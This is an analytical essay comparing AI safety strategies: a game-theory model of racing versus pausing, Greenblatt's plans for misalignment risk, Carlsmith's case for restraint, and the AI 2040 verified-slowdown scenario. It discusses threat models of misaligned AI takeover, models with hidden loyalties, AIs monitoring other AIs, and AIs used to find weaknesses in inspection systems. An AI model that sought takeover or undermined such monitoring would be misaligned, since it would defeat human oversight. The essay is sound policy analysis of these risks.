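where $\Delta$ is its lead and $\sigma$ is technological uncertainty. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by $e^B$, with $B=(1-s)/\sigma$. Call its new chance of winning $P^R$.

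Suppose the rival pauses. By racing, a state raises its chance of winning from $P$ to $P^R$, and winning is worth $W$ more than a safe defeat. But racing also brings a catastrophe with probability $(1-s)P^R$, which turns a payoff of 1 into $-C$. Pausing is at least as good as racing if this expected loss is no smaller than the expected gain:

$$(1-s)\,P^R\,(1+C) \;\ge\; W\,(P^R-P)$$

which rearranges to

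$$C \;\ge\; \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})(1-P)-1$$

Here $P$ is the state's own chance of winning if both pause. The threshold rises with the winner's advantage and with the chance of losing, so a state that expects to lose an honest contest is more tempted to cheat. If the rival races instead, pausing pays only above a higher threshold:

$$C \;\ge\; \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-P)-1$$

For two equal states with $W=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. The table shows one state's expected payoffs below and above the lower threshold.

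| Choices | $C=1$ | $C=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.572 | 0.327 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.060 | −0.185 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.025 |

At $C=1$, a catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.275, although both would get 0.5 by pausing. At $C=3$, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses, so a moratorium is stable, but a race is also stable because neither state wants to pause alone. A state prefers to pause while its rival races only if $C$ is above 8.86.

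A moratorium can fail when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. At $C=3$, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. Racing then raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38% and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.15, so the laggard breaks the moratorium.

The thresholds also depend on how risky governments think a race is. If they put the risk at 5% instead of 15%, the lower threshold for equal states rises from 1.59 to 2.93. Reducing the winner's advantage to $W=0.7$ while keeping the risk at 15% lowers the threshold to 0.81, so a credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could make a moratorium easier to keep.

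### What the model assumes about cheating

The model has no inspectors. A state that races while its rival pauses faces no sanctions, and the rival cannot reverse its decision to pause. Roussel and colleagues mention verification only in a footnote, as a practical matter that could affect whether a moratorium is feasible. The lack of enforcement strengthens their result in one way, because at $C=3$ equal states keep the moratorium even though they could cheat without punishment.

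Each state still has to believe that its rival is pausing. With the payoffs in the table, pausing is the better choice at $C=3$ only if a state thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause. That threshold rises to 79% at $C=2$ and falls to 20% at $C=5$. Inspections would therefore help most when governments are worried enough to want a moratorium but not enough to pause without good evidence that their rivals are pausing too.

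Roussel and colleagues make generous assumptions about the pause. In their model, it carries no risk and always ends with one state safely building superintelligence, because the two states' chances of winning add up to 1 even when both pause. This is closer to slow, careful development than to MIRI's halt, and it leaves out how to resume safely. They suggest adding a third choice, in which states put more effort into safety while development continues. A verified slowdown would fit there. They also expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more players.

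Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, polls, a US executive order on AI safety and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the US and its allies, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The evidence also concerns only the cost of catastrophe, while $C$ measures that cost relative to the value of winning. If governments have come to value winning more as well, a moratorium may be no more likely.

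### Whether the proposals pass their own test

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a moratorium in its weakest form, without inspection or enforcement, but assume that states do everything needed to maintain MAIM. Much of this is restraint that a suspicious state would have reason to abandon, such as leaving data centres exposed and keeping sabotage limited. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. MIRI has drafted roughly that kind of moratorium, with both features, so it is fairer to compare two enforced agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM could be useful even if a determined rival kept racing, since it would slow the rival down and expose its intentions. By that standard, an imperfect moratorium could be useful too.

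Roussel and colleagues treat racing and pausing more even-handedly, because they use the same payoffs to test whether each is stable. But at $C=3$ both are stable, so the test cannot show how two states that are already racing would reach a moratorium. Because each state chooses only once, the test also cannot show whether an agreement that suits both states now would still suit them in five years, after one has pulled ahead.

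Stability is also a matter of degree. A moratorium that collapses after ten years fails a strict test of stability, but it might have allowed ten years of safety research. The chance of collapse belongs in the conditional risk $r_1$ in the earlier formula, where analysts can weigh it against what the policy achieves while it lasts.

The two proposals could also support each other. At $C=1$, the equal states would each cheat on a moratorium, but cheating would stop being worthwhile if the chance of the rival discovering the project and shutting it down exceeded 13%. This assumes that a cheat who is shut down gets the payoff of a safe defeat, which is 0. Even at $C=0$, where a state thinks losing control is no worse than losing the race, a 28% chance would be enough. These figures leave out the risk of war and assume that sabotage ends a project for good, which MIRI doubts. If the rival could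 only delay the project, the chance of discovery would have to be higher.

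## Where extra effort helps most: Greenblatt's plans and Carlsmith's three factors

Someone deciding how to spend a career or a grant needs to know what their contribution would change. This is a different question from which policy would be safest. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith both ask where extra effort would do the most good, and neither concludes that everyone should work on the safest plan.

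### Five plans sorted by political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts possible futures by how hard governments and companies try to prevent a misaligned takeover. He calls this political will. With more of it, developers have more time for safety work.

Plan A is a form of verified slowdown, in which a strong international agreement provides about ten years for heavy investment in safety. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety. In Plan C, the leading company has a lead of two to nine months to use for safety. That is too short for people to solve alignment themselves, so the company aims to hand the work over to AI systems quickly, perhaps by improvised methods. In Plan D, a small team with limited compute and little support from the company's leaders tries to get useful safety research out of the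 models and prepare a handover that might be safe. In Plan E, almost nobody is trying to make AI safe.

Charbel Raphael, a critic of the post, collected Greenblatt's estimates in a table and multiplied each plan's probability by its takeover risk:

| Plan | Time or effort for safety | Probability | Takeover risk | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years, by international agreement | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
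| B | 1–3 years, secured by the US government | 10% | 13% | 1.30% |
| C | 2–9 months, from one company's lead | 25% | 20% | 5.00% |
| D | A small team inside the company | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| E | Almost none | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |

The contributions add up to about 38%, close to the 35% chance of misaligned takeover that Greenblatt gave in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* with his colleague Shlegeris. Plan D accounts for more than half of the total. Greenblatt concludes that effort should go mainly into Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of employees and leaders of AI companies.

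Charbel Raphael doubts that the US could spend one to three years on safety without China catching up. In a brief reply, Greenblatt mentioned sabotaging Chinese AI companies, which would carry the escalation risks that critics see in deterrence. The objection hardly affects the total risk, since doubling the risk under Plan B would add only 1.3 points. It matters more for Plan C, which is more likely and also depends on a lead. If Chinese developers are only a few weeks behind, a company has almost no lead to use for safety work.

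### The best plan and the best use of effort

Plan A has the lowest risk, but the two ways to work on it differ greatly in value. One is to make the plan *better*, for example by working out what safety researchers should do with ten years. That work helps only if the plan happens, which Greenblatt gives a 5% probability, so its value is divided by twenty. The other is to make the plan *more likely*. The value of that work depends on the added probability, $\Delta p$ in the opening formula, and not directly on the 5%.

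The formula compared a policy with a single default. Greenblatt has five plans, so the gain from raising the probability of one plan depends on which other plans become less likely. The next table applies the formula to his estimates and leaves out costs. The cuts of a tenth are invented for illustration.

| Change | Fall in overall risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Move 1 point of probability from D to A | 0.38 |
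| Move 1 point from D to B | 0.32 |
| Move 1 point from E to D | 0.30 |
| Move 1 point from D to C | 0.25 |
| Cut the risk under D by a tenth | 2.03 |
| Cut the risk under C by a tenth | 0.50 |
| Cut the risk under A by a tenth | 0.04 |

Shifting a percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C achieves about two thirds as much as shifting it from Plan D to Plan A. Persuading one company's leaders to use their lead on safety is therefore better if it is more than one and a half times as easy as getting an international agreement. That seems likely, since only one board has to agree, rather than both the US and China.

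Research that would help a small, poorly supported team does even better if it can remove a tenth of the risk. To match it, a campaign would have to shift 5.3 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, more than doubling the chance of an agreement. But if the research removed only a hundredth of the risk, the campaign would need to shift just over half a point. The case for Plan D therefore depends on how much a few people with little compute can achieve, which is also where MIRI and its critics disagree.

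Greenblatt's estimates are also averages for each kind of world. Companies that choose to spend a lead on safety are probably more careful in other ways. A reluctant company that gives in to pressure may end up with a risk well above 20%, in which case moving a point from D to C gains less than 0.25.

The estimates cover only takeover by misaligned AI. In the podcast, Greenblatt put the chance of some catastrophic failure, including takeovers by authoritarian humans, at about 50%, so the table leaves out about 15 percentage points of risk. If an international agreement made a takeover by authoritarian humans more likely, it would lose part of its advantage.

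A person can recommend one plan to governments and work on another without contradiction. Greenblatt later contributed to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends an agreement of this kind but does not predict one. *AI 2040* came with a higher estimate of the remaining risk.

### Three factors that can partly replace each other

Greenblatt's plans differ mainly in how much time they provide. Carlsmith asks what else makes a society able to cope with dangerous AI. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), he names three "security factors":

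- **safety progress**, the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely;
- **risk evaluation**, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step in development would be;
- **capability restraint**, the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

In Carlsmith's model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built, and a safety range, which covers AI up to the most powerful it could build safely. The developer has to keep its frontier inside its safety range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation estimates where the frontier and the range lie, and restraint keeps the developer from building AI beyond the range. He compares this to exploring a dark cave that contains toxic slime. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a flashlight to find it, and the self-control to wait until it has melted.

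One factor can partly make up for another. If safety techniques improve faster than capabilities, developers rarely need to stop. If the techniques fail altogether, enough restraint could still prevent disaster, because nobody would build superintelligence. Carlsmith calls that outcome "costly non-failure", since humanity would survive but lose some of the main benefits of superintelligence. Better evaluation reduces the need for restraint, because a developer who knows roughly where danger begins can leave a smaller margin than one with poor tests.

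The factors also depend on each other. Safety research needs time, which restraint provides. AI systems that do alignment research would reduce the time needed, but their work would still take some. Restraint relies on evaluation, because governments and companies need evidence to decide when to stop and when to continue. A careful developer cannot make up for a careless one, because each has its own frontier and safety range.

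This makes it harder to rank efforts separately. A year of delay helps more if researchers have promising work to do during it, and a new technique helps more if companies have time to apply it. Research aimed at Plan D may also lower the risk under Plans A, B and C. The gains in the table above are therefore only a first approximation, and a field that put all its effort into one factor would probably see diminishing returns.

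Carlsmith aims to improve society's competence where extra effort has the highest expected value, rather than to guarantee safety however hard the problem turns out to be. Someone who prepares only for a world in which any old phone could run a hostile superintelligence will favour highly coercive global controls, with all their drawbacks. Even so, Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he wants to improve humanity's chances in that case too.

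### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) looks at restraint in detail. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and says he speaks only for himself. Anthropic would be subject to the restraint he discusses, and it employs people to do the technical safety research he defends.

Carlsmith argues that if humanity needs more time to make the next generation of AI safe and doesn't take it, humanity loses control or dies. Opponents of restraint who admit that this could happen are in effect saying that, in those cases, "our plan is to die". Carlsmith therefore wants governments and companies to develop ways to slow or stop AI development now, so that they can use them if the evidence of danger grows.

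Delay does harm even in an ideal world, because people go on dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent. Carlsmith puts an individual's background risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and that of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

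Greenblatt's estimates fit that judgement. Going from Plan D to Plan B adds one to three years and lowers the risk by 32 percentage points. Going from B to A adds another seven to nine years but lowers the risk by just 6 more points, or 0.7 to 0.9 points a year. That rate is well above the 0.1% threshold but about equal to the 0.75% one. The later years of a long slowdown are therefore easy to justify to someone who gives great weight to future generations, but marginal for someone who counts the lives of people alive today. This comparison is rough because the plans differ in more than length.

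Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, but more pessimistic about international agreements. A national regulator can examine a company's safety case, keep the company's secrets and approve the next step without building any AI itself, much as an aviation authority certifies aircraft.

He thinks agreements between rival countries are much harder, for two main reasons. The first is that limits on chips weaken as algorithms improve, and a rival's work on algorithms is hard to detect. This problem led MIRI to propose a research ban. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate's plausible range is five to fourteen months,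 so the project with a tenth of the compute could take anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years. A pause might slow research on algorithms, while AI systems that do such research might speed it up.

The second is deciding when development may continue. To judge whether an American project was safe, international inspectors might need to see its most valuable algorithms, and some of those inspectors might work for China. Leaked algorithms would also help secret projects and so shorten the pause. If countries shared everything instead, the leading country would have to give up its advantage. An agreement that never approves further development avoids the difficulty, but Carlsmith doubts that it would last for decades or attract enough support. He prefers a system that sets safety standards for each new level of capability and lets developers who meet them proceed.

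Overall, he guesses that a large coalition could use controls on compute to prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. He expects those first years to be the most valuable for alignment research.

### How restraint could do harm

Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. No neutral authority stands above the great powers, so international restraint tends to lead to a single joint project or to one country with enough military superiority to impose the rules. Ordinary domestic regulation has less of this problem. He also notes that unrestrained development could concentrate power in a few companies or governments, and he leaves open which danger is greater.

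Restraint could also cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states. Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Badly designed restrictions might cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. And if progress builds up during a pause and then arrives all at once, society may have no time to adapt.

Carlsmith still considers restraint worth serious effort, but he disagrees with some of its advocates who, he says, want safety researchers to stop working on alignment and campaign only for a ban. That would make sense for someone confident that humanity survives only if it bans advanced AI for several decades. Carlsmith thinks technical work makes a difference in many realistic futures, both with and without restraint.

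### Can advocacy change political will?

Greenblatt's probabilities are forecasts, though they are easy to read as fixed. In *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), the head of the think tank CeSIA objects that Greenblatt's plans treat political will as a given when people can change it. The objection is only partly fair, because Greenblatt says that the priority under Plan E is to increase political will, and a company that moves from Plan D to Plan C has changed its mind. Carlsmith expects political will to change, perhaps dramatically, and supports efforts to inform the public, but he attributes much of the change to AI's growing effects on people's lives. Neither estimates how far a given amount of advocacy would shift the probabilities, and the ranking cannot be settled without that estimate.

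There is little evidence for a large effect. The CeSIA essay, whose author acknowledges an interest because the think tank does this kind of work, reports that 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. But AI also improved greatly over those years, so the increase might have happened without any campaign. A better example comes from Canada, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI brought together members of parliament from several parties who signed a public statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. This suggests that one person can get the subject onto an agenda, though a treaty would require much more.

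In studies of persuasion, ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods known, moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay concludes that officials need to hear the same message many times from independent people, and that funders should stop treating this repetition as waste. The finding could equally well support the view that advocacy is expensive.

The better argument for more advocacy is that so few people do it. By one estimate, US AI governance has about 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates. CeSIA's head would like at least as many advocates as researchers, and says the think tank was the first to present on loss of control at three major international institutions. If that is typical, the next few advocates could achieve much more than the average one. However, the staffing estimate comes from a former advocacy group, and a shortage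 of advocates doesn't prove that more would succeed.

Events may matter more than either. The essay concedes that Mythos, an Anthropic model that alarmed governments about cyberattacks, may have raised awareness more than all civil society groups combined. But in the author's meetings with ministerial staff, that concern didn't extend beyond cyberattacks to loss of control. On this view, advocates prepare officials to draw the right conclusion from the next shock. Their work would have little visible effect until a shock came, and most of its value would depend on one coming in time.

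Advocacy can also reduce the chance of a good policy. The policy analyst Dean Ball fears that early action would lock in bad rules. The AI writer Richard Ngo warns that raising alarm without concrete proposals can intensify the race to build AI, as happened when people worried about AI founded new AI companies. CeSIA's head replies that advocates now have specific requests to make, such as enforcing the EU's code of practice for AI developers. This reply answers Ngo better than Ball, because Ball is worried about the quality of the rules themselves.

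Finally, predictions about political will can affect it. Like Roussel and colleagues, Carlsmith argues that two countries may both rush or both go slowly, depending on what each expects of the other. A government that keeps announcing that an agreement is impossible gives its rival a reason to race, and may then see its rival's racing as proof that it was right.

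## AI 2040: five plans compared with probabilities

In July 2026 Greenblatt and five colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which compares a similar list of plans through stories about the years to 2040. The nonprofit behind it, the AI Futures Project, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which a race to superintelligence ends in extinction or in permanent rule by a few people.

In the story *AI 2040* tells, a US president in 2029 can choose among five plans: a verified slowdown (Plan A), sabotage of China's AI projects (B), using up a lead (C), a race at nearly full speed (D) or an indefinite shutdown (S). *AI 2040* recommends Plan A. In the stories about Plans B, C and D, negotiations with China fail because the US will not let China check American compliance. The ranking of the plans therefore depends heavily on whether the US would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.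 Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group behind *AI 2040*, discussed the president's choice in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### How the slowdown would work

In the recommended scenario, the US proposes a deal and China accepts. Chip makers and the owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI compute. Meanwhile, all training of new models stops. Companies keep running their existing models while engineers fit the data centres with devices that can detect training.

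Research resumes in 2030, but regulators slow it whenever they lack confidence in its safety. Companies must publish nearly all their AI research, although customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders can then look for dangerous methods or hidden loyalties in the models, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Regulators prefer progress from larger training runs to progress from better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm.

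In 2035 the best AIs match top human experts in every field, and the countries pause again. For about five years, huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment in secured data centres while AIs from other developers monitor them. A careful move to superintelligence begins in 2040.

To discourage cheating, the US builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where each would struggle to defend them against the other. If the deal collapsed, both would lose the compute they had added since signing it. AI 2040 calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, but here the two governments agree on the targets in advance and put them far from their own cities.

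### Scenario scrutiny

AI 2040 tells a story in order to put its own policy through "scenario scrutiny", a test in which a policy's supporters write a detailed and plausible account of how it succeeds. If they can't explain how one year leads to the next, or if the policy has ugly side effects, they have found a fault that a more abstract proposal would hide. The AI Futures Project believes most AI policy proposals would fail this test.

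The exercise changed the plan. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the group says that ideas it liked often turned out to contradict other parts of the story, so it had to choose between them.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, explains the rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The story assumes that America makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. It therefore tests whether the deal could survive Chinese cheating, but not whether the US government would want it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a stress test cannot assume the political change on which the policy depends.

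Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy who works for an AI developer, complains more generally that it is easy to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and that the detail makes the story seem more coherent than it is. The authors reply that writing a consistent scenario is very hard. Both points can be true, because writing out the steps exposes contradictions, but each added step also makes the whole story less likely while making it more vivid and persuasive. Scenario scrutiny can therefore show that a plan is broken, but not how likely a plan is to work.

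The test is also uneven, because the rival plans got much shorter stories. Thomas Larsen, who started the project and had the final say on its content, acknowledges in *Plan A* (2026) that nobody has publicly worked through any alternative in nearly as much depth. He would like to see full scenarios for four plans that might compete with the slowdown:

- an indefinite halt;
- domestic regulation that might later grow into an international deal;
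- treaties that limit each country's stock of AI chips;
- a single international project.

### Whose estimates they are

Eli Lifland, another author, wrote the supplement that compares the plans. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces its table. The time and outcome figures are Lifland's medians, assuming the US attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column is the range across five authors: Lifland, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Greenblatt and Romeo Dean.

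| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage of China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Spending a lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
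| Race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Domestic regulation is a variant of spending a lead in which the government imposes a delay of at least two months. The table has no figures for the shutdown.

All five authors consider the race the most likely course, with probabilities from 25% (Lifland) to 50% (Larsen). Friedman also reports that they give the slowdown 3–15%, but the summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours gives 5–20% for the slowdown "or something like it".

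Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but is confident that the slowdown is substantially better than sabotage, spending a lead or racing. AI 2040 calls the race "atrocious" because companies would probably lose control of their AIs. If they kept control, a president or chief executive could use the AIs to become a dictator, and rival powers might go to war to prevent American domination. Sabotage could buy more time than spending a lead, but it could also lead to war. AI 2040 also warns that a government might carry out the sabotage but skip the safety work it was meant to allow.

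Extra time explains only part of Lifland's ranking. Spending a lead lengthens the dangerous period by about five weeks compared with a race, but raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 15 percentage points. Sabotage adds at least another ten months but only 10 more points. The amount of safety work varies far more than the time. Lifland expects about 200 researcher-years of it in a race and a million in a slowdown, which also has 200,000 times as much compute.

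### Promoting a slowdown or domestic regulation

If advocates move one percentage point of probability from the race to the slowdown, the overall chance of avoiding takeover rises by

$$0.01 \times (72\% - 25\%) = 0.47 \text{ percentage points}$$

The same shift towards domestic regulation gains 0.20 points, since regulation gives a 45% chance. The slowdown is therefore the better goal unless advocates can make regulation more likely at least 2.35 times as easily as they can the slowdown. Judged by the chance of a great future, the slowdown gains 0.32 points and regulation gains 0.15, so regulation has to be about 2.1 times as easy to make more likely.

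Nobody has measured how much easier it is to promote regulation than the slowdown. Suppose, as a rough guess, that the same effort raises each plan's probability in proportion to its current probability. At the bottom of the estimated ranges, regulation is 2.7 times as likely as the slowdown (8% against 3%), so advocates should choose regulation. At the top, it is only 1.7 times as likely (25% against 15%), so they should choose the slowdown. These estimates therefore can't settle the choice, even for people who accept all of Lifland's other figures.

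Regulation could also lead to an international deal, and since August the AI Futures Project has itself suggested that the US might start with domestic measures. If a third of the added chance of regulation turned into a verified slowdown, each point of that added chance would gain 0.29 instead of 0.20, and regulation would have to be only 1.6 times as easy to promote.

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt also disagree about the race, which Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding takeover and Greenblatt gives 55%. The next table uses their figures for the race in the calculation and keeps Lifland's for the other plans.

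| Chance of avoiding takeover in a race | Gain per point moved to slowdown | Gain per point moved to regulation | How many times as easy regulation must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Kokotajlo) | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| 25% (Lifland) | 0.47 | 0.20 | 2.35 |
| 55% (Greenblatt) | 0.17 | −0.10 | regulation never wins |

On these figures, pessimism about the race strengthens the case for both policies but reduces the slowdown's advantage. The last row makes little sense, because it implies that regulation makes a race more dangerous. Someone as optimistic as Greenblatt about a race is likely to be optimistic about a regulated race too, so changing one estimate and leaving the others alone is misleading.

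A fairer calculation uses each author's own figures throughout. For spending a lead, which is close to domestic regulation, Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover at about 70% and Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. For the slowdown, the individual authors' estimates of that risk range from 19% to 30%.

On Kokotajlo's figures, moving a point from the race to the slowdown gains 0.60 to 0.71, while moving it to spending a lead gains 0.20. The slowdown is therefore at least three times as valuable, about the same ratio as on Lifland's figures. On Greenblatt's figures, the slowdown gains 0.15 to 0.26 and spending a lead gains 0.25. These figures favour working on the company, because the slowdown gains at most 0.01 more and the company is probably easier to persuade.

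His 2025 estimates pointed the same way, but less strongly, because they gave a slowdown only a 7% risk of takeover. In *AI 2040*, no author's estimate of that risk is below 19%. The comparison is imprecise because some of these figures are for a particular story and others are for a plan in general. Lifland, for example, puts spending a lead at 40% in the table but at about even odds in the story. Still, the disagreement is too large for definitions alone to explain. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt recommend the same treaty, but they disagree about how much safety a single careful company could achieve, and that determines where extra effort should go.

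### Why they do not recommend a shutdown

In the shutdown story, the US and China agree to a halt much like the one MIRI proposes. Larsen says the conditions for resuming could include progress on alignment, reliable lie detectors or enhanced human intelligence.

AI 2040 says this plan "might be better" than its own. It describes the plan's simplicity as a real advantage, because well-meaning regulators with little expertise would find it harder to get wrong. Under the slowdown, regulators must repeatedly judge whether the next step is safe, and one bad judgement could be fatal.

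The team still prefers the slowdown because it expects any deal to break down eventually. It thinks a halt could plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade. Researchers would have had less to work with while capabilities were frozen, so they would enter that race knowing less about alignment than after a slowdown. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the team doubts people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but thinks they can delay it until the world is ready.

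Alexander sees the same danger in moving too slowly. The main nuclear arms treaties between the US and Russia lasted for decades but have now expired, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The group calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it, which sets another deadline. Alexander also shares Carlsmith's concerns about improving algorithms and about other catastrophes during a delay.

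An example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on the life of the deal. The table gives the chance of avoiding takeover.

| | Deal lasts until alignment is solved | Deal fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 90% | 50% |
| Halt | 97% | 40% |

The halt does better than the slowdown if the deal lasts, because nobody risks building expert-level AI before alignment is solved. If the deal fails, the slowdown does better, because its AIs have already done useful safety research. If half of all deals fail, the slowdown gives 70% and the halt 68.5%. If only a fifth fail, the halt gives 85.6% and the slowdown 82%. The two are equal when about 41% of deals fail.

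Friedman reports that the group itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Lifland's 72% chance of avoiding takeover is for a slowdown that the US *attempts*, so it should already allow for such failures. If so, it implies that failed deals turn out surprisingly well. Even if every deal that lasted avoided takeover, the failed ones would have to avoid it about 42% of the time to bring the average to 72%, compared with 25% for a race that starts at once. Deals that failed after the main danger had passed would explain some of this difference, and the rest would have to come from safety work that survives the collapse.

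Tom Davidson challenges that optimism in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The slowdown lets countries build vast amounts of compute while rules keep it out of the most dangerous research. If the rules break down, developers can move all of it into that research at once. Kokotajlo accepts that compute might be 10 or 100 times as plentiful by then. Larsen cites an estimate that a tenth of the compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower. If the same relationship holds for increases in compute, ten times as much would shorten a one-year race to about two months.

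AI 2040's solution is the data centres in Mongolia and Canada, since the added compute is supposed to be destroyed if the deal collapses. Davidson replies that even a few days' delay could be fatal. A country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown devices, disrupt its rival's armed forces and fly in troops to protect its data centres. It could also have millions of expert-level AIs look for weaknesses in the inspection system. Davidson suggests building limits into AIs everywhere so that they refuse such work, and keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres.

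This criticism could remove the main argument for choosing a slowdown over a halt. If the extra compute lowered the slowdown's chance after a failed deal from 50% to 40%, the halt would do equally well if the deal failed and better if it lasted. Larsen suggests a version that restricts compute more and algorithms less, which would leave less hardware to redirect and be easier to enforce.

### Would the deal suit both countries?

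Friedman doubts that the US and China could find terms that both would accept, even if both feared losing control of AI. The slowdown gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Those terms would attract China, but the US is most likely to refuse them. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, China would see it as containment.

The AI Futures Project expects China to agree to a deal because it is behind, and its leaders will recognise how terrible that position is as AI improves. If so, better evidence could make the deal much more likely. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still choose weaker AI that they control. In that case, working towards a deal would add little to its probability, even if the project is right that the slowdown is the safest plan. A similar problem arises in the game-theory model of Roussel and colleagues,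 where the country that is behind has the most reason to break a moratorium.

The technical obstacles may be easier to overcome. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But Friedman notes that, by the group's own assessment, many of the necessary devices do not exist yet, and important work on them has not begun or is behind schedule. He would start with crisis hotlines, advance notice of large projects and limited inspections, and treat the full slowdown as a distant possibility.

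*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that even a working inspection system would not settle what each country may do with its compute. The plan details how governments would see each other's compute and how they could destroy it, but gives almost no procedure for deciding which uses to permit. Without one, a dispute over a single risky experiment could force governments to choose between giving way and ending the agreement.

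### Krier's objection to state power

Krier fears the governments that would enforce the deal. He argues that states have historically committed far worse abuses than companies, and that the plan gives officials control over research, computing and robots. He also thinks the plan assumes too much in advance. He prefers the trial and error through which societies usually adapt to technology, with precautions for a few specific risks such as biological weapons. He argues that if developers had paused at GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, they would know much less about AI safety today.

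The authors reply that their plan gives society ten extra years for trial and error. They want to pause only once AI is about as capable as people can control, so the example of GPT-2 does not apply. They deny wanting a central planner. Many companies would compete, each country would regulate its own, and the public could examine the research behind officials' decisions. The US president can already commandeer companies or block exports of their models, and openness would make it easier to see how a president used those powers.

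This answers the charge of secrecy well but the worry about power less well, because the public can watch a government abuse its powers and still be unable to stop it, especially in China. One author conceded in the comments that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are today, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

Readers also complained that the reply accused Krier of misrepresenting views he merely disagreed with. The authors later softened its tone and withdrew two claims, according to Hamamoto.

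Alexander responds to a related fear in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). The plan mainly regulates specialised chips that cost around $40,000 each and are not used in ordinary laptops or phones. This should reassure people who worry about their own devices, at least until dangerous AI can run on ordinary hardware. This argument does not address Krier's concern about what officials could do to companies and researchers.

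How much that concern matters depends on how dangerous the race is. On Lifland's figures, the slowdown raises the chance of a great future by 32 points, so only a very large added risk of repression would cancel the benefit. But for someone who thinks a race has a 95% chance of avoiding takeover, a slowdown can add at most 5 points of protection, which a modest risk of repression would outweigh. Krier thinks a sudden, uncontrollable leap to superintelligence is unlikely, so he can reject the plan even if he fears governments no more than its authors do.

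### Pethokoukis on the economics

In the story, real GDP grows by about 50% in 2032. Every American adult receives $45,000 that year from fees on compute and robots, and about $1 million in 2035. By 2038 only 17% of people have jobs. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers such growth a fantasy and doubts that people would accept the loss of work. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), he says he would treat a scenario with one absurd premise the way jurors may treat a witness who lies about one important fact, by disregarding the rest.

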